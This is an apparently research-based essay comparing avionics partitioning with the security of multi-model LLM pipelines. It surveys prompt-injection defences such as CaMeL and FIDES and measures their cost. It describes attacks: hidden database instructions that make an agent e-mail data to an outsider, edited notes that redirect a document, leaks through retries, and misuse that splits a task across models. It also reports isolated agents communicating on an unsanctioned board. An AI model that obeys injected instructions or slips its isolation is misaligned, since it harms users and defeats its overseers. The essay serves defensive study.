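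**Names.** Microsoft examined 1,470 tool servers and found 775 tools that shared a name with another tool. The most common shared name was "search", which appeared on 32 servers. If the travel model has two tools called "search", one for e-mails and one for hotels, the name alone doesn't identify which one it is calling. Some software refuses such a combination, and some adds a unique prefix to each name. Li and Gao's *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) found that hosts call the tool a model requests without independently verifying its identity, so a mix-up may go unnoticed without such a safeguard.

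Tools with the same name don't necessarily do the same thing. Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, drew 400 servers from a registry of 24,135 and compared the descriptions of the 2,766 tools on those that ran. Only 2.8 percent of the descriptions were near-duplicates, and each matched another tool on the same server. This suggests that tools on different servers in a random set will rarely have almost the same description. However, developers don't choose tools at random. They may well connect a pipeline to two search services if it needs good search results, and a sample of one server in 60 would seldom include both.

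A model can get data it isn't allowed to read by asking another model that is. Suppose the travel model is allowed to read only the traveller's calendar, while an office assistant model is allowed to read everyone's. If the travel model asks the assistant when the finance director is free, the assistant might look it up and pass on the answer. The calendar service receives a valid request from a model with permission, but no information about who wanted the answer. *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (2026), a study of 6,137 MCP server projects, calls a closely related problem "caller identity confusion".

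An aircraft platform identifies the sender of a message by port, and a partition that manages a shared device can check each request against that sender's rights. The office assistant could do the same only if the software around it recorded where each request came from and enforced the original requester's limits. Prompting the assistant to be careful would leave the decision to the model.

### Stored memory and files

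Many pipelines keep information between runs, such as notes on a traveller's preferences, files that one agent leaves for another, or the history of a long conversation. Suppose the e-mail model misreads a message and stores a note that the traveller refuses to fly before noon. The travel model will keep rejecting morning flights even after the developers fix the e-mail model, because the note is still there.

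Storage can turn a low error rate into a much higher one. Suppose the e-mail model writes a false note in 1 percent of runs, nobody deletes notes, and any false note in the store spoils the booking. Run number *n* then goes wrong with probability 1 − 0.99^*n*, which is 1 percent for the first run and 18 percent for the twentieth. On average, about 10 percent of the first 20 bookings go wrong, compared with 1 percent if each run started with an empty store. A team that always tested with an empty store would measure 1 percent and miss the increase.

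Li and Gao observed a fault of this kind in ordinary conversation histories. After they removed a tool that a model had used, its name remained in the history. If the model then output a call to the tool, the host tried to run it without checking whether the tool still existed.

Even an error-free exchange can affect later ones. Paturi and colleagues repeated their questions after an exchange in which the model had used the tool for its proper purpose. Of the 1,056 answers that the unneeded tool had made wrong, 410 were now correct, but 232 answers that had stayed correct despite the tool were now wrong. Some of these changes may be due to chance, since the researchers asked each question only once under each condition.

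A restart clears a flipped bit from the fuel application's data, but restarting a language model with the same stored notes reloads the false note. Clearing the whole store would remove it, along with all the pipeline's useful notes about the traveller.

Avionics developers can also calculate when a reading such as an engine's oil temperature becomes out of date. No such calculation exists for a travel preference, which may hold for ten years or change tomorrow. A pipeline could delete every note after a month, but that would also delete correct notes, and a false note could cause many wrong bookings before then.

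Deleting the false note may not be enough either. If another model has since summarised the traveller's preferences, the summary contains the error too. Finding every copy requires a record of which runs read the note and what they wrote afterwards. A pipeline that stores only its latest notes doesn't have this record, or anything like the trace data of DO-178C.

Stored notes also make it unclear which system a test covered. A note such as "always book the cheapest room" can change a pipeline's behaviour as much as a new configuration table entry can change an aircraft platform's, but a model may add the note between two runs without anyone reviewing it.

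Models may also exchange information through storage that their developers didn't intend them to share. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that roughly 1,200 agents meant to be isolated had communicated with each other on an unsanctioned message board. An integrator who analysed only the intended stores would miss such a channel, just as an engineer can miss an undocumented path inside a multicore chip.

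### Batches on a model server

Even models with separate tools and files may run on the same server, which processes requests from many customers in batches to use its hardware efficiently. The number of requests in a batch can change the answer to each one.

The cause is that computers store most of the numbers in a language model with a limited number of digits and round after each addition. In an example from Thinking Machines Lab's 2025 article *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a computer that keeps three digits adds 1,230 and 23.4 and gets 1,250 instead of 1,253.4. The total of a longer list can therefore depend on the order in which the computer adds the numbers.

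*CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes how batch size can change the order in which a processor adds numbers. If a request arrives alone, the processor may split its list of four numbers between two units, each of which adds a pair. If four requests arrive together, the processor can keep both units busy without splitting any list, so each unit adds whole lists from left to right.

Suppose the travel model must choose between hotels in two Lisbon districts, Alfama and Baixa. Its score for each is the sum of four numbers, and the computer keeps three digits.

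| Next token | Numbers to add | Exact sum | Alone, in pairs | In a batch of four, left to right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alfama | 10.0, 0.04, 0.04, 0.04 | 10.12 | **10.1** | 10.0 |
| Baixa | 10.0, 0.01, 0.06, −0.04 | 10.03 | 10.0 | **10.1** |

When the processor adds Alfama's numbers from left to right, it gets 10.04, which it rounds to 10.0, and the same happens with each remaining 0.04. When it adds them in pairs, it combines two of the small numbers into 0.08 before adding them to 10.0, and the total rounds up to 10.1. The rounding works the other way for Baixa. The travel model therefore books a hotel in Alfama if its request arrives alone and in Baixa if three strangers' requests arrive at the same time, whatever those requests contain.

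A language model can answer the same question differently even when its temperature, which controls the randomness of its choices, is set to zero so that it always takes the token with the highest score. Developers often assume that this setting makes answers repeatable. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, asked a large Qwen model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and received 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

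Such changes seem to happen only when two tokens have almost equal scores. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, compared 32,640 token choices by a small model when it processed texts alone and in batches of 32. Batching changed 62 choices, or 0.19 percent, and all 62 were among the 4.3 percent with the closest scores. Processing the texts alone a second time changed nothing, so batching caused the differences rather than chance variation between runs. A low rate per token can still affect many answers, because a changed token becomes part of the input for every later token. In a test on mathematics problems, 53.8 percent of the generated answers differed somewhere between the two batch sizes.

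The effect doesn't grow steadily with the load. In an illustrative test in *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), a prompt gave the same answer alone, in batches of 32 and 128 copies, and among 128 mixed requests, but a different one in a batch of eight. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that one model's results didn't depend on the batch for texts of 512 tokens, but did for texts of 384 tokens in smaller batches. A supplier that tested only 512-token texts, or only the heaviest load, could wrongly conclude that the problem didn't exist.

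The remedy is to keep the order of addition the same for every batch size. With this change, all 1,000 of Thinking Machines Lab's answers were identical, but a test workload that normally took 26 seconds took 55, or 42 after some optimisation. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34 percent in another serving program, and recommends deterministic inference mainly for debugging and reproducibility.

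Zhao and colleagues found that fixing the order of addition could reduce a server's throughput by up to 74 percent. Their faster method processes each new prompt by itself, then pads the batch with dummy entries to a constant size while the model writes its answer. Its throughput was 15 to 324 percent higher than with a fixed order. They guarantee the same output whatever else the server is processing, as long as the model, settings, hardware and software stay the same. These conditions are close to a usage domain, and the method provides the isolation that is normally missing. However, customers who rent a model depend on the provider to adopt such a method.

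For a single answer, the effect of batching is largely unimportant, because language models usually choose their tokens partly at random anyway. The birthplace in both versions of the Feynman answer is acceptable, and there is no obvious reason why batching should favour worse answers over better ones. But batching can make test evidence misleading. Suppose a supplier tests the travel model at temperature zero on an idle server and gets the same correct booking 100 times. The supplier may conclude that the booking is certain, though it has only tested an idle server. The fuel application's 7.2 milliseconds had the same weakness, because its supplier measured them with the other core idle. An integrator who later sees a wrong booking may also be unable to reproduce it.

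### Cached prompts

Customers also share a server's memory. With prompt caching, the server stores intermediate results for a prompt and can reuse them when a later prompt begins with the same text, which saves computation and speeds up the response. If customers share the cache, one of them can send a text, time the response, and infer from a fast one that somebody else recently sent a prompt with the same beginning.

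In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested 17 providers for prompt caching in September and October 2024. They sent prompts from one account, then sent prompts with the same beginning from a second account, and checked whether the second account's responses were faster than responses to new prompts. They detected caching at eight providers, seven of which shared a cache among all their customers. At least five providers made changes after the researchers contacted them, so these figures apply to 2024.

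The leak let the researchers check whether somebody had sent a particular text, but not reconstruct an unknown prompt word by word. They suggest giving each user a separate cache, which would stop the leak between users and probably slow the system only slightly, because different users rarely send prompts that begin with the same long text.

Avionics engineers worry about shared caches because they can cause delays. Robust time partitioning allows such delays within limits. A prompt cache only makes responses faster, so it could easily stay within those limits and still reveal information about another customer. Rushby's stricter standard allows no effect on performance, so it would rule out a cache shared between customers.

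Caching may also change results slightly. Gu and colleagues repeatedly sent the same text to an OpenAI model that converts text into a list of numbers. Each number in the fast responses, which probably came from the cache, usually differed from the normal one by between 0.00001 and 0.0001. They suspect the cache stored its results with fewer digits. In a model that writes text, such a difference could decide between two tokens with almost equal scores. Separate caches would prevent strangers' requests from causing this, but a user's own earlier requests still could.

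## Pipelines built with enforced separation

Software around a language model can control what enters the context window and which tool calls are carried out, but it can't make the model ignore part of that window. In 2023 the programmer Simon Willison proposed an assistant made of two models. The privileged model receives the user's request and can call tools, but is never given the text of an e-mail or a web page. The quarantined model reads that text and has no tools. The software stores the quarantined model's answers under names, so the privileged model can have "summary 1" displayed on the screen without reading it.

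*CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) describes a gap that Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind found in this design. Suppose a user asks the assistant to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting, and Bob's address is in the meeting notes. An attacker who can edit the notes can't change the assistant's steps, but he can replace Bob's address with his own, so the assistant sends him the document. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025) presents the DeepMind team's own system, CaMeL, which keeps the two models and also records where every value came from.

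### A hotel booking under CaMeL

Suppose a traveller asks for the cheapest hotel in Lisbon for her meeting and adds that the dates are in her e-mail. CaMeL's privileged model, which does the planning, turns this request into a short program in a restricted form of Python before any software has opened an e-mail. A simplified version might look like this:

```
emails = search_email("Lisbon meeting")
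dates  = ask_reader("When is the meeting?", emails, answer=DateRange)
hotels = search_hotels("Lisbon", dates)
book_hotel(cheapest(hotels), dates)
```

The second line passes the e-mails to the quarantined model, which has to answer with a range of dates. The planning model only determines how the e-mails, dates and hotels move from one step to the next, and never sees them.

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, executes the program. It tags each value with its sources and with the people who may read it. A value derived from others inherits their tags, so the dates carry a tag for the e-mails they came from. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy as a Python function that receives the tool call, its inputs and their tags, and allows or denies the call, with a reason. The travel agency might allow a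 booking when the dates come from the traveller or one of her colleagues, and otherwise have the software ask her to confirm.

Suppose the search also returns the hotel's advertisement urging the traveller to reserve by Friday. Only the quarantined model reads it, and at worst that model returns Friday as the date of the meeting. The interpreter finds that the dates depend on a message from an unknown sender, so it asks the traveller instead of booking the room. The advertisement can't cause a second booking, because the program contains only one booking step.

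The division also helps protect privacy. Extracting dates is easier than planning, so the quarantined model can be a small one that runs on the traveller's own computer. The company that supplies the planning model then never receives her e-mails.

### Counterparts on an aircraft

CaMeL's parts correspond fairly closely to the mechanisms of a partitioned platform, with the interpreter in the role of the kernel.

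| Aircraft platform | CaMeL | Where they differ |
|---|---|---|
| Partition | Separate context windows for the two models, one of which has no tools | Both models may run on a server that other customers share |
| Port | A named value that the interpreter carries between steps, sometimes with a fixed type | A value of type "text" can contain anything |
| Configuration table | The program and the policies | A model writes a new program for every request |
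| Health monitor | The interpreter's check before each tool call | The response may be a question to a busy person |

With these mechanisms, text in an e-mail can no longer add an action to the plan, because the enforcement doesn't depend on a model's judgement. It can still influence which of the planned actions happen. If the program books a hotel only for meetings longer than a day, an e-mail with false dates can determine whether it books one. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler et al., 2026) calls this branch steering and doesn't count it as a breach, since the planning model wrote both branches from trusted information.

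That reasoning depends on the program having sensible branches. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, reran CaMeL on a task that asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The planning model wrote a program with a branch for each available tool, and the file's contents determined which branch ran. With the policies switched off, the researchers' attack succeeded because untrusted text could again determine the agent's actions.

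An integrator writes an aircraft's configuration tables once and checks them before flight. CaMeLoT adds a comparable check to CaMeL. It converts the program into a finite set of states, and a tool called a model checker examines every path through those states for one that breaks a rule. For the travel agency, a rule might be that the program never charges the traveller's card before she has approved the price. If the model checker finds a violation, the planning model uses it to repair the program before any tool runs, so there is nothing to undo. The conversion simplifies loops, so CaMeLoT may reject some safe programs.

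An integrator can avoid qualifying a large table generator by checking its output with a small independent program. CaMeL takes a similar approach, which suits it even better because nobody knows how to qualify a language model as a generator.

### What still gets through

CaMeL does not check whether text is true. If the organiser of the Lisbon meeting mistypes the date, every tag is still correct and the traveller gets a room for the wrong night. An attacker can exploit the same weakness when the user's request tells the assistant to rely on a document. According to Garby and colleagues, the original CaMeL evaluation recorded two successful attacks. In one, the user asked the assistant to make a payment described in a file that the attacker had changed. In the other, from the benchmark's travel tasks, the assistant quoted hotel reviews word for word, and the benchmark counted this as a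 successful attack because it looks for certain text. Four independent systems failed on cases like the payment one, so Garby and colleagues regard this weakness as a limit of the whole approach.

Someone also has to write and maintain the policies. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran all their experiments without policies, partly because they would have had to choose arbitrarily among many possible ones. If a cautious policy asks the traveller to approve every message from a new sender, she may soon approve them without reading them. The CaMeL team acknowledges this problem and calls it user fatigue.

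CaMeL's guarantee covers data that tools return, but the planning model must treat the tool descriptions as trusted, so a malicious tool server could put instructions in them. *Think Twice Before You Act* (2026) proposes Tool-Guard, a separate defence against such descriptions that isolates the planning. On a standard set of tasks, an agent with Tool-Guard used about 1.45 times as many tokens as an undefended agent.

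The tags can also miss that one value depends on another. In a simplified version of an example from Garby and colleagues, a program should keep a bank balance secret. A variable starts as "rich", and the program changes it to "poor" if the balance is below a limit. When the balance is high, the interpreter skips the change, so it never tags the variable as depending on the balance. The variable still reveals that the balance is high, and the program is allowed to send it to anyone.

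Information can also leak outside the interpreter. When a program fails, CaMeL's surrounding software has the planning model try again, and the tags don't carry over between attempts. Whether a policy blocked an attempt reveals one bit of information about the secret, so an attacker who can cause many attempts could recover it bit by bit. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) attributes part of the difficulty to Python, whose handling of errors and data types makes strong guarantees about information flow hard to obtain.

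Garby and colleagues responded with a small programming language for agents and a computer-checked proof that its interpreter tracks every flow. The property they proved resembles Di Vito's equation, adapted to models that choose words at random. If a program doesn't deliberately override the labels, changing the secret or untrusted inputs must not change how often each result appears to an observer who is not entitled to those inputs. Like Di Vito's model, the proof has a gap, since it allows a program to reveal information by failing to finish.

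### Two protected agents in a row

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested whether CaMeL's protection is composable, as ED-124 requires of applications on a shared platform, and found that it isn't.

The researchers built a system of three agents, each with its own CaMeL interpreter and with GPT-5.2 in both roles. An orchestrator received a request to send a summary of all job applicants to a colleague, Julie, on Slack. It called a database agent to fetch the data, then a notification agent to send the message. The researchers had hidden an instruction in the database to e-mail the data to an outside address.

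The first two agents kept to their plans because neither planning model received the data. But the orchestrator put the summary inside its request to the notification agent, whose planning model treats everything in a request as coming from its user. That model therefore treated the hidden instruction as a command and wrote a program that also sent the e-mail, even though every agent had worked as its developers intended.

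The e-mail and travel models could fail in the same way. If the e-mail model's summary becomes the travel model's request, the advertisement becomes part of that request, and a CaMeL interpreter around each model would not prevent this. Peters-Gill and colleagues proved that if a system has more than one agent and at least one tool that returns untrusted data, some request will let that data influence an agent's plan. The proof assumes only that users may ask the agents to pass any tool's result to another agent.

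Multi-CaMeL splits the connection between agents into two channels. One carries the instruction, and the interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. The other carries named values, which the receiving agent's program can use but its planning model can't read. A travel-booking agent, for example, would receive the instruction "book a hotel for the dates provided" and a separate value for the dates. This design is much closer to a port than a summary in a context window is, because the type of traffic on each channel is fixed in advance.

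The researchers compared the designs on an adapted version of AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark in which an assistant does 97 tasks in a simulated office, bank, Slack workspace and travel agency while attackers hide instructions in the data. Across five models, with 949 attacked cases for each, 12.9 percent of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2 percent with CaMeL in each agent, and none with multi-CaMeL. The attacks that succeeded against separately protected agents all crossed from one agent to another, as in the Slack example. One of the five models, GPT-5.5, resisted every attack without protection. The researchers warn that this doesn't make it immune, because stronger attackers have beaten every leading model in other tests.

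### Isolation, labels and design patterns

*IsolateGPT* (Wu, Roesner and colleagues, 2024) separates applications from one another rather than planning from reading. In an ordinary assistant, the descriptions and data of all installed applications share one context window. A flight-booking application can then see personal details that the user gave to a medical one. A ride-sharing application could direct the model to inflate a competitor's fares whenever the user compares prices. Even benign applications may conflict, as when one for writing fiction instructs the model to be imaginative and one for diagnosing symptoms instructs it to be objective.

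IsolateGPT gives each application its own model and context window. A central program, the hub, sends the user's queries to the right application and passes requests between applications in a fixed format, with the user's permission. In the researchers' benchmarks, it could do everything their version without isolation could, and it took less than 30 percent longer for about three-quarters of the queries. This is conventional partitioning, with one partition per application. It doesn't protect an application's model from what that application reads, so a hostile message could still misdirect an e-mail application within the limits of its permissions.

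*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) describes a third approach, FIDES, in which every piece of data carries two labels. One records whether the source is trusted, and the other records who may read the data. When two pieces are combined, the result takes the stricter label of each kind. If an assistant reads an untrusted e-mail, its whole context window becomes untrusted, and the policy blocks any consequential tool call from then on.

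A simple agent would soon be unable to act, so FIDES hides untrusted data behind names, as CaMeL does. When the planning model needs to know something about the data, it can ask a separate model whose answer has a restricted form. For example, the traveller might ask the assistant to create a calendar entry if any of her latest e-mails proposes a meeting. The planning model needs only a yes or no. The policy can accept that answer, although it comes from untrusted text, because a single bit can't carry an instruction from a hostile e-mail. The separate model then extracts the details into a form that the calendar accepts, without the planning model reading them.

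The guarantee does not cover what an attacker could infer from the order of tool calls, timing or the length of network messages. Costa and colleagues considered a stronger guarantee too restrictive because it would essentially forbid an agent from writing anything public once it had read something secret.

FIDES is also the clearest example of a design that has moved beyond research. On 20 May 2026, Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced its release in Agent Framework, the company's toolkit for building agents. Developers can now add the labels and checks to their own agents, but the release doesn't show how many working pipelines use them.

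Other developers may prefer to give up some of an agent's freedom from the start. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) describe six ways to do this in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*. They think general-purpose agents built on current kinds of model are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees, so their designs are narrower. All six follow the principle that untrusted text, once an agent has read it, must not be able to trigger any action with harmful side effects.

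| Pattern | How it works | What the agent gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Any response to what it finds |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes the list of tool calls before reading anything | Changing the plan, although hostile text can still alter the inputs |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Free comparison between documents |
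| Dual model | Willison's privileged and quarantined models | Direct sight of the data by the model that plans |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program first, as in CaMeL | Steps that the program didn't foresee |
| Context minimisation | The software deletes the user's request once the model has turned it into an action | Later answers that refer to the original wording |

For an assistant that books restaurants and hotels, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend the dual-model or the code pattern.

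### Tasks, tokens and time

The survey *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) summarises CaMeL's result on AgentDojo as stopping nearly all attacks with comparable task performance. Reruns by Garby and colleagues suggest that task performance is comparable only if the policies are off. The table gives their results for the banking tasks with GPT-5.2, including those for Randori, the agent they built in their own language. It also gives Microsoft's results with the older GPT-4o, as simple averages over the four AgentDojo settings. The two groups used different models and tasks, so only rows from the same group can be compared.

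| Agent | Source | Tasks completed without attacks | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, policies off | Garby and colleagues | 67% | 1 of 240 |
| CaMeL, policies on | Garby and colleagues | 38% | 0 of 231 |
| Randori | Garby and colleagues | 75% | 2 of 432 |
| No defence | Costa and colleagues | 84% | 152 |
| FIDES, policies off | Costa and colleagues | 61% | 21 |
| FIDES, policies on | Costa and colleagues | 50% | 0 |

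CaMeL's policies reduced the number of completed tasks by nearly half and stopped one additional attack. Most of the protection came from the separation itself. In 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attacker needed a tool call that a program for the user's task would never contain. But a benchmark with nine fixed attack goals is weak evidence of how often real attackers would attempt attacks like the other 47, which are the ones the policies are meant to stop.

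Separation also takes more computation, and how much more varies widely. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) and *AttriGuard* (2026) measured CaMeL on AgentDojo, while *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) applied it to agents that operate a computer through its screen.

| CaMeL compared with no defence | Tokens read | Tokens written | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, median task, GPT-4o (*Indirect Prompt Injections*) | 2.8 times | 2.7 times | not given |
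| AgentDojo, average, Llama 3.3 70B (*AttriGuard*) | 3.9 times | 6.9 times | 7.4 times |
| AgentDojo, average, Gemini 2.5 Flash (*AttriGuard*) | 10.6 times | 28 times | 14.4 times |
| 17 computer tasks (*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*) | 1.6 times | 35 times | not given |

The median is probably lower than the averages partly because a few tasks need many attempts before the program works. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, the average task took 165 seconds instead of 11. A traveller might accept that delay for a hotel booking but not in a conversation. The cost can still be small. The 17 computer tasks cost $5.40 in total, about 32 cents each, counting only the models the researchers paid to use.

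The lost tasks support the serious objection that these designs forbid much of what people want from an assistant, which is to read their messages and work out what to do next. TypeGuard, another system with enforced policies, completed 15 of 21 Slack tasks with its policies off and 8 with them on. Garby and colleagues quote its developers as explaining that many tasks "involve flows that no secure policy would admit". If the traveller says "do whatever the organiser asks in her e-mail", the assistant has to follow instructions in an e-mail. A policy based only on the source of an instruction can't permit this and also stop an attacker who writes from the organiser's account.

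The objection is right for tasks where the next step depends on what the agent reads, and the share of such tasks varies with the type of work. Costa and colleagues put 5 percent of AgentDojo's office tasks, 10 percent of its travel tasks, and over 40 percent of its banking and Slack tasks in this category.

Randori recovers some of these tasks by letting the program declare in advance that it will trust a particular file. With Qwen3.7-plus, this raised the share of tasks completed from 62.5 to 75 percent. With GPT-5.2, it also let through the only two successful attacks, in which a malicious payment request had replaced the file's contents. A reviewer can at least find the declaration in the program.

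The rest of the loss comes from models working poorly within the restrictions, and it shrinks as models improve. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested five models on 112 multi-step professional tasks from the AssetOpsBench benchmark. Using CaMeL in each agent reduced the share of tasks completed by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Multi-CaMeL reduced it by less than one further point for those two. Costa and colleagues saw the same effect when they replaced GPT-4o with o1, a reasoning model, which raised FIDES's score on the travel tasks from 41 to 68 percent.

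Filters and better-trained models reduce task completion far less than any of these designs do, but attackers who adapt to them still get through some of the time. Simple measures can miss many attacks even when the attacks are fixed. *CapLite* (2026), which presents a defence for small models, reports that 969 of 7,432 attacks (13 percent) succeeded when the user's request was repeated after the untrusted text. The comparison is less clear for the strongest models, since GPT-5.5 resisted all of AgentDojo's attacks without added defences. An operator who trusts such a model's record can reasonably leave it unrestricted for reversible actions like a free cancellation.

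For payments, the operator needs to know the worst the agent could do. Microsoft advises designers to assume that a model's mistake or a prompt injection can trigger any action the agent can take for its user. Under that assumption, a policy that stops unapproved payments is worth having even if it never blocks an attack in testing, much as memory protection is worth having on an avionics platform where no application has yet written to the wrong address.

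## Describing a language model well enough to accept it separately

Designs like CaMeL limit what one model's text can do to another model. Even if they prevented all unintended influence between models through context windows, tools and servers, the travel model would still need separate acceptance. For that, its supplier would have to define its function, list the conditions for its use and keep its configuration fixed.

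### Functions

Engineers begin a hazard analysis by listing functions and asking what would happen if each one stopped or went wrong. The fuel application has one function, so its failures are easy to name: no figure, a wrong figure or a late one. The travel model books hotels only because its instructions tell it to. It can also write software, translate contracts and answer medical questions, and nobody, including the company that trained it, has a complete list of its other functions. DO-178C aims for software that performs only its intended functions, but customers buy a general model largely for functions nobody listed.

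One could instead treat the model as a platform and the operator's instructions and tools as the hosted application. Like a model's developer, a platform supplier doesn't know in Task 1 which functions its product will serve. But a platform performs no aircraft functions until applications are installed, whereas all of a model's abilities are available from the start to anyone whose text reaches its context window.

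An operator can limit what a language model can do by restricting it to one use. If a travel-booking model's only tools are a hotel search and a booking service, engineers can work out what happens when either goes wrong. The model's text is harder to bound because it can still write anything in a reply to the traveller. The analysis also covers only that application, so an operator with different tools could reuse little of it.

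### Harm from models that each work as intended

Developers usually test models for misuse one at a time. A strong model that refuses harmful requests can look safe to release, and so can a weak model that may accept them but lacks the skill to carry them out. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, tested what an attacker could do with one of each. The attacker splits up a harmful task and gives the strong model only the difficult parts that are harmless in themselves, and the weak model the easy but harmful parts.

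In one experiment, the goal was to produce a program that did a useful job but contained a deliberate security flaw. The researchers created 300 cases by pairing each of 100 programming exercises with three possible flaws. They also had each model attempt the task alone, first in one go and then in the same steps, to check whether dividing the task was enough.

| Weak model | Alone, in one go | Alone, in steps | Combined with Claude 3 Opus |
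|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0% | 0% | 10.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 2.0% | 3.3% | 42.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 24.3% | 17.0% | 49.7% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 25.3% | 16.3% | 31.3% |

Claude 3 Opus never succeeded alone. The gain for Mixtral is small enough to be chance, but the gain for Llama 2 70B is far too large for that. On a separate set of 130 hacking tasks, the best pair succeeded on 21.5 percent, while its weaker member alone succeeded on 10.8 percent. A language model wrote the test cases, another judged the results, and all the models are now old, so the exact rates matter less than the size of the increase.

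Partitioning would not have prevented any of this. The models shared no context window, tools or memory, and the attacker carried text between them through their ordinary inputs and outputs. Claude correctly answered harmless programming questions, as it was meant to. Jones and colleagues write that adversaries exploit such systems by "using them as they are designed". Both parts met their requirements, but those requirements didn't cover what someone might make by combining the outputs. An aircraft's integrator is a company that the authority knows and that must analyse the combination, whereas anyone with access to two language models can integrate them.

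A pipeline could do the same thing by accident. Suppose an employee asks a company's assistant for help with a false expense claim, and the software divides the request among three models. One produces a sample hotel invoice, another fills in dates and prices, and a third files the document. A model that received the whole request might refuse it, but none of the three has a reason to refuse its own step.

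Later work extends the result. Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs*, found that fine-tuning an open model on harmless answers from a well-guarded model could close about 40 percent of the gap between the open model and an unrestricted strong one on dangerous chemistry tasks. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Breach by a Thousand Leaks*, argue that even refusals no attacker can break are not enough for safety. How often people do this in practice is unknown, and *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (2026), which studies harmful goals split into innocent-looking queries, notes that its experiments do not establish this.

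The essay *AI safety is not a model property*, from AI as Normal Technology, argues that defences against misuse "must primarily be located outside models". That seems right for this type of harm, since a developer can't remove the answers that helped the attacker without also removing them for honest programmers. Testing pairs of models, as Jones and colleagues recommend, would help, but each new release would have to be tested with every model already available.

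### Usage domains and system cards

The system card is the closest thing to a usage domain that language-model providers publish. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined the public documents of nine providers and found that seven publish numerical safety results. The system card for Claude Opus 4.7 is more than 200 pages long.

Cards therefore contain plenty of evidence, but in a different form. A card reports how often a model did something in tests that its developer chose. An integrator can't use Anthropic's separate injection rates for coding and web browsing, for example, to work out the rate for a traveller's e-mails. Some figures don't describe the version customers use. Abraham and Bucknall note that parts of the Opus 4.7 card give the highest result across several internal versions, including some without safeguards, which is a sensible way to estimate the worst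 a model could do.

Someone could try to write a usage domain for the travel model. Several of the invented conditions below guard against effects that researchers have measured, such as models behaving differently when the number or order of their tools changes.

| Condition | What could check it |
|---|---|
| The context window holds at most 20,000 tokens | The software that fills the window |
| The model is shown the same six tools in the same order | The software that fills the window |
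| The server's arithmetic does not depend on other customers' requests | The provider |
| E-mails are in English or Portuguese | A language detector, with occasional mistakes |
| E-mails state their dates clearly and contain nothing that could pass for an instruction | A reader who understands the e-mail |

Ordinary software can enforce the limits on length and tools. The condition about clear dates and instructions matters most for preventing wrong bookings, but checking it takes a system about as capable as the travel model, and that system would need its own usage domain. On the aircraft platform, by contrast, every condition was a quantity with a limit or a list of permitted services.

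The list of conditions would also have to be complete. Avionics suppliers can miss conditions too, but they can see from a processor's design which shared parts to examine. Few developers would have guessed that the order of tool descriptions could matter, and they could not have learned it from the model's design.

### What testing can establish

A supplier can measure how often the travel model fails even without a complete description of it. Tests that find no failures set only an upper limit on the failure rate. To show with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below *p*, the supplier needs about 3/*p* independent bookings without a failure, or about 3,000 for a rate of 1 in 1,000.

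| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed, with no failures |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |
| 1 in 1 billion | about 3 billion |

If one trial fails, the number needed to show a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 rises to about 4,700. Running these numbers of simulated bookings is practical, and the results may be all the evidence an operator needs for work that staff can easily undo.

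But the trials have to be independent and resemble real use. If developers generate 3,000 e-mails from 30 templates, and the model handles every e-mail from a template in the same way, they have only 30 independent trials, which support a claim that the failure rate is below about 10 percent. The calculation also doesn't apply to an attacker, who chooses the inputs most likely to fail.

The more steps a task has, the more reliable each step must be. If each of 20 steps succeeds 99 percent of the time, failures are independent and any failure spoils the result, the whole task succeeds with probability 0.99²⁰, or about 82 percent. To reach 99 percent overall, each step could fail only about once in 2,000 attempts, and showing that would take about 6,000 failure-free trials per step. If the failures are not independent and all occur in the same few difficult runs, the task succeeds up to 99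 percent of the time. At worst, each failure spoils a different run and the task succeeds 80 percent of the time, so independence is close to the worst case. A supplier that tests the steps separately can't tell where in this range the pipeline falls.

Aviation authorities do not judge software by such counts either, but by development assurance, which consists of the requirements, reviews, traced code and coverage tests that DO-178C calls for. Showing a rate of one failure per billion flight hours would take about 3 billion failure-free hours, and the fleet of 100 aircraft in Rushby's calculation flies only about 10 million hours in its lifetime. So it would be unfair to reject language models just because nobody can test them to one failure in a billion.

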